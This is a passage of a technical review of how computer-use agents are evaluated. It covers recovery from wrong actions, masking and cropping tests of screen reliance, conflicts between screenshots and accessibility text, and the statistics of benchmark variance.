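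### Returning to an earlier state

Finishing a task after a mistake doesn't necessarily mean undoing the mistake. Bang and colleagues tested whether agents could restore an earlier state with a method they call ReTrace:

1. An agent completes a task, and ReTrace keeps the run only if its recorded actions succeed in three consecutive replays.
2. Bang and colleagues choose a point in the run as the target state. In the PDF example, this could be the moment when the File menu is open.
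3. ReTrace replays the run up to that point. The same model, now under instructions to go wrong, then takes the machine somewhere unrelated, usually in a single action. The case counts only if the benchmark's evaluation script now reports failure.
4. The agent under test takes over and has a limited number of steps in which to recover.
5. ReTrace replays the rest of the original actions from wherever the agent stopped. Recovery succeeds if they complete the task and the screenshot before the replay matched the target.

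Write $s'$ for the state in which the agent stops and $o'$ for its screenshot. Let $o_k$ be the screenshot of the target state, and $a_k, \ldots, a_n$ the remaining actions. The function $T$ now gives the state after a whole sequence of actions, and $g$ is again the evaluation script. Both of these conditions must hold:

$$g\big(T(s', a_k, \ldots, a_n)\big)=1, \qquad \text{SSIM}(o', o_k)\ge 0.99.$$

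SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images are, with a value of 1 for identical images.

Matching screenshots aren't enough, because the machine's hidden state may have changed. Suppose the original agent copied a paragraph and was about to paste it. While off course, the model copies something else. The agent under test then closes the extra window, and the document looks as it did before. When ReTrace replays the paste command, it pastes the wrong text, and the evaluation script reports failure. Bang and colleagues give the example of a configuration file that has changed without any sign on the screen.

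The replay detects a hidden change only if it affects the remaining actions or the final check. If the agent deleted an unrelated photo, both conditions could still hold. Bang and colleagues define two states as equivalent if the same later actions lead to the same results, but each test runs only one sequence of actions.

The screenshot check catches cases in which the replay works even though the old state hasn't returned. For example, a keyboard shortcut may open the right program from almost any window. ReTrace counts recovery as a failure whenever the two checks disagree. In a sample of such cases, human judges agreed that recovery had failed 81.2% of the time, so ReTrace probably counts some successful recoveries as failures.

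Agents also have trouble with hidden state in longer tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists failing to recover hidden state among the known failures on OSWorld 2.0, along with losing constraints and skipping checks. In July 2026, the best system fully completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks.

### Recovery with and without an instruction

Bang and colleagues first let each agent continue with the original task and its full history, including the wrong action. They didn't tell it to recover. On OSWorld, with one wrong turn to undo, the agents restored the target state in the following shares of cases:

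| Agent | Up to 2 steps allowed | Up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

An explicit instruction to return to the target raised recovery rates by an average of 17.9 percentage points across OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. In a version of the test that also gave the agent a written description of the target, UI-TARS-1.5-7B recovered in 27% to 32% of the short OSWorld cases, depending on its settings. EvoCUA-32B's recovery rate was at most 4% on OSWorld but 14% to 20% on WindowsAgentArena.

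Bang and colleagues conclude that agents often can recover but don't use this ability. The results support this for the act of going back to an earlier state. But the agent was also told that something had gone wrong and shown a screenshot of the state to return to. An agent working alone would have to notice the error and choose the right state itself. Telling the agent about the error without showing it the screenshot would reveal how much of the gain came from knowing where to return.

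The low rates without an instruction may also understate what agents can do. For example, an agent might close the unrelated window, return to the File menu and click "Export to PDF". It has then recovered and continued the task, but moved past the target state. ReTrace then replays the click on "Export to PDF" with the menu already closed, which may cause a failure.

This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse with ten steps than with two. Bang and colleagues take this drop as evidence that extra steps don't solve the problem. They also found that the agents' reasoning rarely resembled the recovery instructions, which suggests that most weren't trying to go back. But an agent can close an unwanted window without describing it as recovery. Checking whether the agent ever reached the target state would help show whether it had recovered.

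A separate experiment suggests that the content of the recovery agent's history matters. Bang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a recovery procedure during complete OSWorld tasks. The success rate was 39.4% without the procedure. With it, the rate was 44.3% when the recovery agent's history stopped at the target state, 40.5% when the history also included the later steps, and 40.2% with no history. These are averages of three runs that varied by a percentage point or two, so the advantage of the shorter history is probably real but needs a larger test.

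### Does a completed step simply leave less to do?

WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 did better on WorldGUI's trim-step tasks (52.1%) than on the other changed starts, perhaps simply because less work remained.

If that were the only difference from the default start, the earlier rough model, with six equally reliable steps, would predict the following rates when one or three steps are already complete:

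$$0.676^{5/6}\approx 0.72, \qquad 0.676^{3/6}\approx 0.82.$$

The actual score was 20 to 30 points lower, so something must have outweighed the benefit of having less to do.

As suggested earlier, harder base tasks could explain some of the gap. The choice of applications can't explain all of it, because this agent scored 60.0% from the default start even in the media group, its worst. Longer tasks within each group could explain more. But under the same rough model, a score of 52.1% implies about ten remaining steps, and only the VLC tasks average that many. There are only 49 changed VLC versions, so most of the 119 trim-step versions must come from other applications.

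Some of the loss therefore probably came from agents misjudging which steps were already complete, a failure that Zhao and colleagues observed. Successes don't always show that an agent noticed the completed steps, because it can pass some trim-step tasks by harmlessly repeating them.

*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests cases where a phone setting is already as the user wants it and clicking the switch would undo that. It pairs each phone screenshot containing a switch with two instructions, one to turn the setting on and one to turn it off. One instruction requires a click, while the other matches the setting's current state, so the agent should stop. An agent that always clicks or always stops gets at most half of the cases right.

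| Model | Clicked when a change was needed | Clicked when the setting was already right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.2% | 20.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 95.0% | 39.2% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 97.6% | 40.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3% | 48.3% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5% | 64.1% |

Every model clicked less often when the setting was already right, so none ignored the screen completely. But all of them still clicked too often in these cases, and OS-Atlas-7B clicked in most of them. Some of these clicks missed the switch. OS-Atlas-7B hit the switch in 28.7% of the cases where it should have stopped, which would have reversed a correct setting.

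Other AI models had labelled the switches as on or off, and a manual check of 200 samples found 91% of the labels correct. Even a perfect agent would therefore appear to make some mistakes. Label errors could account for a good part of Qwen-2-VL-72B's unnecessary clicks, but not for most of OS-Atlas-7B's.

These are mostly small models from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5.1's trim-step score. A more direct test would run one current agent on the same half-finished tasks twice, once with no record of the completed steps and once with an accurate record. The remaining work would be identical, so any difference in success would show how much the agent relied on the record to know what had been done.

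## Can reliance on the screen be measured directly?

Testers can measure part of an agent's reliance on the screen directly by altering the screenshot without changing the machine itself. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) hid the button that an agent had to click. OS-Genesis-8B, a small open model, still clicked near the same place in 98.8% of cases. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a screenshot and a text description that contradicted each other, and recorded which one the agents followed.

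Most of these tests look at a single decision, whereas a success rate from a changed start covers a whole run.

### Hiding the target

Cheng and colleagues took single steps from recorded tasks on phones, websites and desktops. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction for that step, such as "click Export to PDF", and answers with one action. For each agent, they kept only the steps it had got right, then altered the screenshot and asked again. Their measure of sensitivity is the average loss of accuracy:

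$$\Delta_P = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Acc}(\pi(q,o)) - \text{Acc}(\pi(q,P(o)))\big].$$

$q$ is the instruction, $o$ is the original screenshot and $P(o)$ is the altered one. $\text{Acc}$ is 1 for a correct action and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all steps. The correct action is still to click where the button used to be, so a large loss of accuracy suggests that the agent was using the picture of the button. In a changed-start test, by contrast, a large loss of accuracy is a bad sign.

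Masking hides the target under a black block, and editing hides it by filling the area with colours from the surrounding pixels. A third test crops the screenshot to the quarter that contains the target and enlarges that quarter to full size.

A second measure, visual memory consistency (VMC), is the share of clicks that stay within 50 pixels of the agent's original click:

$$\text{VMC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert p_i' - p_i\rVert \le 50\big].$$

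$N$ is the number of steps, $p_i$ the original click and $p_i'$ the click after the change. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives the loss in points, followed by the VMC, for six of the 11 models tested:

| Agent | Masked | Edited | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4; 98.8% | 7.7; 98.7% | 96.2; 95.6% |
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3; 99.5% | 1.8; 97.2% | 47.0; 0.7% |
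| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6; 79.5% | 37.0; 54.2% | 44.6; 0.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9; 60.6% | 27.2; 64.7% | 56.6; 0.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 43.5; 49.0% | 41.0; 54.8% | 38.9; 0.4% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8; 46.0% | 36.4; 56.0% | 42.9; 1.3% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of these agents rely more on memorised positions than on reasoning about the screen. The masking results alone are weak evidence for this, because the rest of the layout still shows where the button was. Suppose the instruction is to click "Export to PDF" and a black block covers that command in the open File menu. Every other command is legible, so a careful person would probably click the block. Editing removes the block but still leaves a gap in the menu.

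Some of the losses also come from sensible behaviour. With the target masked, AgentCPM-GUI-8B went back, went to the home screen, waited or declared the task complete in 18.2% of cases. In one example, GUI-R1 noticed the block and turned to the search box. All of these count as errors in the scoring, although looking for another route is reasonable when a button has disappeared.

The black block may itself distract some agents. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost more when the target was masked than when it was edited out, and GUI-R1-7B lost less. Covering an irrelevant part of the screen with a block of the same size would show how much of the loss is unrelated to the target.

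### Cropping the screen

Cropping gets around the problem of the layout, because the button stays in view but moves. If $c$ is the corner of the screen inside the chosen quarter, a button at $p$ moves to

$$p' = c + 2(p-c).$$

On a screen measured from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, a button at (200, 300) moves to (400, 600). OS-Genesis-8B almost always clicked near the old coordinates and lost nearly all its accuracy. A related model, OS-Genesis-7B, clicked near the old coordinates in 86.0% of cases. These clicks are much stronger evidence of memorised positions than the masking result, since the agent could have found the named button in the screenshot.

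The evidence would be even stronger if we knew that the agent got positions only from the screenshot. Cheng and colleagues used each developer's own prompts and allow for agents that receive data besides the screenshot. An accessibility tree that still listed the old coordinates could produce the same behaviour.

The other nine models moved their clicks, with a VMC below 6%. They still lost 36.5 to 62.0 points, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning. But an enlarged quarter of a screen is an unusual image, with larger buttons and much of the context missing, so ordinary grounding errors could explain a good part of the loss.

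Aguvis-7B's results show why one test isn't enough. The model clicked near the target's old position 97.2% of the time when the target had been edited out, but almost never when it had been moved. The most likely explanation is that the model looks for the button and, if it is missing, clicks where the layout suggests it should be.

### What the instruction gives away

Masking and cropping tests specify which element the agent should click, so they can't show whether it would have chosen the right step. An agent told to click "Export to PDF", for example, has no chance to click File out of habit. These tests check for memorised positions, while changing the starting screen can also expose memorised steps.

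In one experiment, UI-TARS-7B-SFT's step accuracy was 15.1% with neither the screenshot nor the instruction for the step. Adding a screenshot with the target masked raised this to 53.8%. The instruction made little difference, at least for this model.

Guessing could account for part of the 15.1%. A click counts as correct if it lands within 0.14 of the reference point, with the screen's width and height each scaled to 1. That area covers about $\pi \times 0.14^2 \approx 6\%$ of the screen, so a random click will sometimes count as correct. An agent that guesses a common button position would do better.

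Keeping only the steps an agent got right also makes comparisons between agents unreliable. In the ordinary test on AndroidControl, one of the phone datasets, AgentCPM-GUI-8B got 85.8% of steps right and OS-Genesis-8B got 44.6%, so the two agents were then tested on different sets of steps. If OS-Genesis-8B relies on usual positions, it will mostly have succeeded on steps where the buttons were in those positions, and these are the steps where repeating an old click looks most consistent.

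### Removing the screenshot or the instruction

Cheng and colleagues also removed one source of information at a time, for actions that don't need coordinates. The table shows how often four agents still chose the correct action:

| Agent and input | Wait | Press back or home | Complete | Scroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, screenshot only | 82.6% | 5.4% | 64.8% | 31.3% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, instruction only | 99.3% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 58.0% |
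| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, screenshot only | 72.2% | 27.1% | 73.2% | 48.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, instruction only | 97.8% | 85.9% | 98.9% | 80.0% |
| Aguvis-7B, screenshot only | 87.5% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 49.8% |
| Aguvis-7B, instruction only | 96.8% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 47.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, screenshot only | 76.3% | 1.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, instruction only | 0.0% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 17.9% |

They call a correct answer that uses only one source a shortcut, but that label can be too harsh. If the instruction is "wait for the page to load", an agent can obey it without a screenshot. Waiting is also a reasonable response to a half-loaded page, even without an instruction.

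It is more suspicious when an agent correctly declares a task complete without being told what the task was. From the screenshot alone, Aguvis-7B did this in 89.2% of cases, perhaps because it recognised the kind of screen on which tasks usually end. But the test covers only steps where "complete" is the right answer, so an agent that always answered "complete" would score 100%. Adding screens from unfinished tasks would reveal such an agent.

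*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed the screenshots from whole tasks. Its benchmark consists of psychology experiments that agents complete in a web browser. Four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3 Flash, repeated four of the experiments with only the page's text and a list of its interactive elements. Two of these experiments used images that the text didn't describe, and the other two were entirely in text. If agents used screenshots mainly to read the material, removing them should have lowered performance only on the experiments with images.

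Scores fell in all four:

- by 53% in an experiment with moving dots
- by 43% in one on recognising images
- by 49% in one on spotting fraudulent emails
- by 31% in one on moral dilemmas, the only fall that wasn't statistically significant

The email experiment still had all its content, and a single screenshot of moving dots couldn't have shown which way they were moving. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the agents used screenshots to navigate the page. So removing the whole picture can show that an agent depends on it, but not which information in it the agent used.

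### When the picture and the text disagree

In tests reported in *ProjGuard* (2026), adding an accessibility tree to the screenshot raised Claude Opus 4.5's task completion from 61.5% to 68.0%, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 59.0%. But the tree makes results from a changed starting screen harder to interpret. If the File menu is open, both the screenshot and the tree may show it, so an agent can respond correctly without using the screenshot.

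Zhang and colleagues built 735 test questions, or probes, from web pages, phone screens and desktop programs to separate a model's use of the screenshot from its use of the text description. In one, the screenshot shows a control labelled "Reservations", but the text description labels it "Budget Truck", and the model has to choose what the control shows. The model answers the same question with only the screenshot, with both sources in agreement, and with the two in conflict. Only one source changes at a time, so a change in the answer can be traced to that source.

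The main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap, includes only probes that the model answers correctly from the picture alone:

$$\text{PFG} = \frac{\text{probes on which it then follows the conflicting text}}{\text{probes it answers correctly from the picture}}.$$

GPT-5.4 answered 93% of 120 web probes correctly from the picture. When the text contradicted the picture, the model switched to the false text on 51% of the probes it had answered correctly. This rate ranged from 30% to 75% across the seven models tested. Two people who were given both the picture and the text for a sample of 120 probes chose the false text about 3% of the time.

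The models could usually read the screen, so misreading doesn't explain their errors. With a prompt instruction to treat the screenshot as authoritative, GPT-5.4's gap fell from 51% to 5%. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the false value from the internal input of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This restored the answer shown in the picture in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when they removed the same number of random pieces of text.

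The text and the screen can also conflict without any editing. On live websites, the text sometimes contained an old value for a clock, counter or price ticker that had since changed on the screen. Four open models followed the outdated text on 38% to 88% of these probes, although there were only 42 probes, from 11 sites. When the conflict came from a descriptive label instead, the models followed the text at most 8% of the time.

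Trusting an outdated accessibility tree is a different fault from following a memorised procedure, because the agent is using evidence about the particular machine, but the evidence is wrong. An agent that receives only screenshots can't make this mistake. Most of the probes also concern a control's text or type, so they don't directly test whether an agent notices an open menu or a completed step.

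### From a wrong belief to a wrong click

An agent's response also depends on how it has to name its target. Zhang and colleagues swapped the text labels of two elements on Android screens, leaving the picture and coordinates unchanged. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tap the element with a certain label, in four different answer formats:

| How the agent names its target | Followed the false text | Wrong action when picture and text agreed |
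|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Element identifier | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Number in the element list | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Text label | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The 0.98 for text labels is probably weak evidence of whether the model relied on the text or the picture. Suppose the picture shows Save on the left and Cancel on the right, and the text has them the other way round. If the agent answers "Save" and the control program looks that label up in the text, the program clicks the button on the right, which is really Cancel. To press the real Save button, the agent would have to answer "Cancel".

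Coordinates avoid that problem, but the model was bad at producing them. It chose the wrong action 43% of the time without a conflict and 50% of the time with one. Some models trained to give coordinates did better. Aguvis-7B followed the false text on only 4% of web probes and 2% of phone probes. This fits the cropping result, in which its clicks moved with the button, and makes it unlikely that it ignores the picture.

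Zhang and colleagues then added an element to the text that wasn't on the screen and asked the agent to use it. Even when answering with coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted on the missing element in 84% of cases and OS-Atlas-7B in all of them. With the other answer formats, the rates were 94% to 100%. The text lists each element's position, so an agent can copy the coordinates of something it can't see. Perhaps Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses the picture when it finds the target there and uses the text when it doesn't.

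A wrong first click often ruined a short browser task. In one experiment, the text was false at the first step and correct afterwards. When three open models followed the false text on tasks that needed at least two steps, they recovered in at most 3% of cases. Some wrong clicks may have been impossible to undo, because the tasks included clicking buttons in a set order.

### The consistency gate

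Zhang and colleagues propose a check called a consistency gate. After the agent chooses an element, the program crops the screenshot around it and asks the model whether the crop shows the intended target. If not, the program checks other elements until one matches.

On browser tasks with swapped labels, the gate reduced the rate of wrong actions from 96–100% to 56–75% across four open models, using about two extra model queries per action. Telling the models to trust the screenshot hardly changed their actions, even though a similar instruction had corrected most of GPT-5.4's answers. A stricter check that refused suspicious clicks prevented many wrong ones, but it blocked 59–77% of actions, so the models completed few tasks.

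The gate worked less well on crowded Android screens, where wrong actions still occurred in 68% to 94% of cases. It also relies on the coordinates in the text being correct.

The gate wouldn't stop an agent from closing the File menu by mistake, because the crop would show the word File and the click would pass.

### Tests on larger models

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched the screenshot. For example, a user might ask the agent to click a red button when every button is blue. The correct response is to stop and report the problem.

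| Agent | Stopped correctly | Stopped correctly after a prompt to check first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 42.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.0% | 23.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The prompt told agents to check that the instruction made sense and matched the screen. GPT-5's success on ordinary instructions stayed at 76.2%, so the prompt didn't just make it stop more often. This suggests GPT-5 could detect many of the conflicts but didn't normally act on them. Huang and colleagues also found agents that mentioned a conflict in their reasoning but carried out the action anyway.

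An agent that continues may still have read the screen correctly. If there is only one plausible button, a helpful person might assume that the user got the colour wrong and press it. The test counts this as a failure, which is right if a wrong click could do damage. But this means the test measures caution as well as attention to the screen.

AgentCPM-GUI-8B almost never stopped here, although masking the target had reduced its accuracy more than any other tested model's. An agent can evidently depend on the screenshot to find a button without using it to check the instruction.

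*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) tested the effect of giving GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots stored in memory. The screenshots helped when the agent had trouble recognising what was on the screen, but made it more likely to follow the stored material as a template when its main difficulty was choosing an action.

There appear to be no published masking or cropping results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Outside testers could produce them, because the tests need only altered screenshots and the models' answers. They could also test whether an agent relies on the screen over its record of past actions, which a changed starting screen can't test. Suppose the agent has just clicked File, but the tester shows it a screenshot with the menu still closed, as if the click had missed. An agent that relies on the screenshot would try to open the menu again, while one that relies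 on its record would click where "Export to PDF" should be.

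## Does a lower score show that an agent follows a memorised procedure?

A lower score doesn't by itself show that an agent follows a memorised procedure. When Zhao and colleagues changed WorldGUI's starting screens, the best agent's success rate fell from 67.6% to 41.0%. That fall could come from an agent that repeats its old procedure in two runs out of five, or from one that never repeats it but finds the new screens harder to handle. To tell these two cases apart, a tester has to look at individual actions and compare those taken after changes that require a different action with those taken after changes that don't.

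### Rival explanations

If the score falls from a changed start, it is tempting to conclude that the agent kept following its usual steps. But the change may have made the task harder in other ways:

| Rival explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is longer | An unrelated program is in front, so the agent has to switch windows first | Add one ordinary step to the default task |
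| The screen is harder to read | A drop-down list covers part of the window | Cover a part that the task doesn't need |
| The state is unfamiliar | The agent has rarely begun a task with a menu open | Keep the same screen but give an instruction for which the usual first step still works |
| The agent plans badly | It notices the open menu but decides to look for the command elsewhere | Check its next actions and its stated reasoning |

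An agent can also fail because it responds to the screen too readily. Bang and colleagues describe an agent that had to right-align some text on a slide. The mouse pointer was already over the alignment button, and the agent clicked it at once without selecting the text. An agent blindly following a memorised procedure would have selected the text first.

Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. One OSWorld task asks the agent to "add a note" to a slide, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 added a comment when the evaluation script checked for speaker notes. If a changed start opened the comments panel, more agents might add a comment, and the score would fall because they had used the screen to interpret the request. When the researchers rewrote OSWorld instructions to include details that the evaluation scripts check, GPT-5's average success rate rose from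 57.6% to 68.1%.

Timing can also lower the score. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents choose an action from screenshots taken before or at the start of their reasoning. If a pop-up opens while the agent is reasoning, a click that was right for the screenshot lands on the pop-up. In a log of clicks, this looks the same as following a memorised procedure, so the tester also needs to save the screenshot that the agent received.

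### How much of the fall could be habit?

A simple model shows why the score can't settle the question. Let $r$ be the share of runs from the changed start that follow the old procedure and fail. The remaining runs read the screen, and their success rate is $c$ times the agent's default rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{success from changed starts}}{\text{success from the default start}} = (1-r)c.$$

For WorldGUI's best agent, the ratio is $0.410/0.676 \approx 0.607$. This gives one equation with two unknowns, so the answer depends on what the tester assumes about $c$:

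| Assumption about runs that read the screen | $c$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| They do as well as from the default start | 1 | 0.39 |
| They lose the same share of their success as people did | 0.912 | 0.33 |
| They lose a quarter of their success | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| They account for the whole fall | 0.607 | 0 |

The human ratio is a reasonable starting point because it shows how much harder the changed tasks were for people who could read the screen. But an agent may find a cluttered window harder to read than a person does, in which case $c$ is below 0.912 and $r$ is below 0.33. When a pre-action has already done some of the work, $c$ could be above 1, which would make $r$ larger.

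The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Using the human value of $c$ gives $r \approx 0.23$ for Agent S2 and 0.54 for UI-TARS-1.5. The higher value may mean that UI-TARS-1.5 follows memorised procedures more often, or it may just mean that it is worse at reading unfamiliar screens.

Even a correct value of $r$ would leave out habitual runs that succeed. An agent that selects cells A1 to K1 again, for example, loses nothing if they were already selected. Let $m$ be the share of all runs that follow the old procedure, and $b$ their success relative to the default rate. The ratio becomes $(1-m)c + mb$, which gives

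$$m = \frac{c-\text{ratio}}{c-b}.$$

A blind procedure would probably succeed from three of the eight WorldGUI starts in the earlier table. With $b = 3/8$ and the human value of $c$, $m$ is about 0.57. Eight hand-picked examples can't give a reliable value for $b$, but the calculation shows that habits may be more common than the failures they cause.

### The first action that should differ

The most direct evidence is what the agent does at the first step where the two starting screens require different actions. That step is the first click if the File menu is already open. In the PowerPoint task with the Animation tab open, it comes after the agent selects the text.

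Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of runs from the default start and in 42 of 100 runs from a changed start, a ratio of 0.6. According to the logs, in 30 of those 100 runs the agent repeated the usual action at the first step where it no longer helped, and then failed, so $r$ is 0.30. The agent succeeded in 42 of the other 70 runs, or 60%, so $c$ is $0.60/0.70 \approx 0.86$. If it had repeated the usual action and failed in only five runs, $r$ would be 0.05 and $c$ about 0.63, so most of the loss would have some other cause.

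*GUITAR* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that overall success rates don't show where or why agents fail. Its method for diagnosing failures combines many runs into one graph and groups screens by what they allow the user to do. A tester could use such a graph to find every run that reached an open File menu, even if the windows looked different.

An agent that clicks File when the menu is already open may still have seen the open menu and clicked deliberately, to close it and begin from a familiar state. Its next action helps to distinguish this from blind repetition. If it clicks File again, it has probably noticed that the menu is closed, but if it clicks where the export command used to be, it probably hasn't.

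A click on File also doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the open menu or saw it and clicked anyway. The difference matters to a developer, because better vision would help only in the first case.

### What the agent says it is doing

An agent's written reasoning can help identify the cause of a lower score. If the agent writes "I need to open the File menu" when the menu is already open, it has probably overlooked the menu. If it mentions the open menu and clicks File anyway, poor vision is a less likely explanation.

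However, an agent's reasoning and its action often disagree. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six phone agents on three collections of recorded tasks. For each step, they compared the agent's action with the correct one and worked out which action its reasoning implied. They call it an execution gap when the reasoning is right but the action is wrong, and a reasoning gap when the reverse happens.

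Execution gaps were more common in 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and task collection. They still affected more than 10% of steps for the largest UI-TARS model (72 billion parameters). A tester who read only the reasoning would therefore sometimes credit an agent with responding to a change when its action did not reflect that change.

Reasoning gaps were more common in a few cases, including AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS on the AITZ collection. Dong and colleagues think these models had learned shortcuts from the screen and instruction to the action, and made little use of their own reasoning. An agent like this could write about opening the File menu but correctly click "Export to PDF".

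An execution gap doesn't necessarily come from habit, because a click in the wrong place also counts as an execution gap. The measurement may also be wrong when the reasoning is vague. The researchers used AgentCPM-GUI, one of the tested agents, to judge which action the reasoning implied, and it had access to the screenshot, so it may have supplied the right action itself. Its judgements mostly agreed with human ones in a sample of 1,800 steps, but the researchers excluded the steps on which the two human judges disagreed, and these probably had the vaguest reasoning.

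An agent's stated reasoning is therefore best used to explain actions the tester has already recorded, and it shouldn't replace that record.

### Changes that leave the correct action alone

A matched change can show how much of the fall comes from an unfamiliar or cluttered screen. In the PDF example, the tester could open a side panel, which changes the picture about as much as an open menu does but leaves clicking File as the correct first action. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of runs from the default start, 74% with the panel open and 50% with the menu open. Clutter then accounts for roughly 6 of the 30 points lost with the menu open, and the other 24 are linked to the need for a different action.

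The comparison is fair only if the two changes are about equally distracting. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping the screen the same and changing the instruction. For example, the File menu could be open in both tests, with one instruction to export the document and the other to select all the text using the Edit menu. In most programs, clicking Edit closes the File menu and opens the Edit menu, so the usual first step still works for the second task. An agent that selects the text but fails to export the document can cope with the unfamiliar screen. The phone-switch test described earlier works in much the same way, with one screenshot and two opposite instructions.

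The cosmetic changes that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made to OSWorld can serve as a control. They varied the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock, the bar that holds program icons. Almost none of these changes affect which steps a task needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when every run used the normal desktop, and 55.7% when two of the three used an altered one. A drop of that size from a changed start would therefore be weak evidence that an agent follows a memorised procedure.

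WorldGUI needs another control, because its agents receive the text of a tutorial that describes the default route. When Zhao and colleagues removed the tutorial, the success rate of their GPT-4o agent fell from 42.9% to 28.6%. These percentages fit only the 56 default tasks in Office, Acrobat and VS Code, so the test apparently left out the changed starts. A tester could run the same comparison from those starts. If the relative fall in success from default to changed starts was smaller without the tutorial, the agent had probably been sticking to the tutorial.

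### Chance differences between runs

An agent's results vary even when the starting screen stays the same. Over ten runs on OSWorld, GPT-5 solved about 42% of tasks in some runs but not others. In a separate set of three runs, it solved 57.6% of tasks on average and 45.4% in all three. A task solved in one run therefore had only about a 79% chance ($0.454/0.576$) of being solved in both of the others.

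Random variation between runs can easily look like sensitivity to the starting screen. Suppose a tester runs each task once from the default start, keeps the tasks that GPT-5 solves, and then runs each of those from two changed starts. GPT-5 would fail at least once on about 21% of these tasks even if the changes had no effect.

An agent's results can vary between runs even when its model is deterministic. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set three smaller models to always choose their most likely output. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still solved some tasks in only some runs, because small differences in timing and machine state remained.

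Repeated runs allow a comparison task by task. Let $L$ be the number of tasks that the agent solves every time from the default start but not from the changed one, and $G$ the number for which the reverse is true. McNemar's test, which the same researchers use, calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}.$$

A value above about 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the start made no difference. If an agent loses 30 tasks and gains 10, the value is 10. If it loses 70 and gains 50, the net loss is still 20 tasks but the value is only 3.3. A tester who knows only the two overall scores can't tell these cases apart.

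### Several versions of one task

WorldGUI's 500 changed versions come from only 111 base tasks. An agent that can't find the Merge & Center button will probably fail most versions of the merging task, so the 500 results aren't independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls groups of related test items like these clusters. If the versions in a cluster always had the same result, each cluster would count as a single observation.

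The changed score of 41.0% is therefore based on the equivalent of 111 to 500 independent results, which gives it a 95% margin of error of about 4 to 9 points. This makes $r$ uncertain even if $c$ is known. With $c = 1$, the estimate of $r$ is 0.39, with a range of about 0.28 to 0.49 if all the results are independent and 0.21 to 0.53 if the versions of each task always agree. These ranges ignore any correlation between a task's default and changed results, which would probably narrow them.

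D'Oro and colleagues used a simulation to show how misleading error margins can be when they leave out some of the variation. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, and the share of experiments in which it does is called its coverage. The researchers could check the coverage because the true value is known in a simulation.

The simulation covered 15 apps with eight tasks each, 27 configurations per task and three runs per configuration, with success rates based on DigiWorld results. The whole experiment was repeated 200 times. Each interval came from a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the results, with replacement, to measure how much the score varies.

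| What the bootstrap samples again | Coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and tasks | about 95% |

The intervals based on runs alone were much too narrow because they left out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks and configurations. Difficulty varied between tasks within the same app with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so a different set of tasks could have produced quite a different score.

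The exact percentages depend on such assumptions. In another simulation, where tasks differed much less, intervals based on runs alone had 60% coverage. The full method had 100% coverage, so its intervals were wider than necessary. In both simulations, leaving out the differences between tasks made the intervals too narrow.

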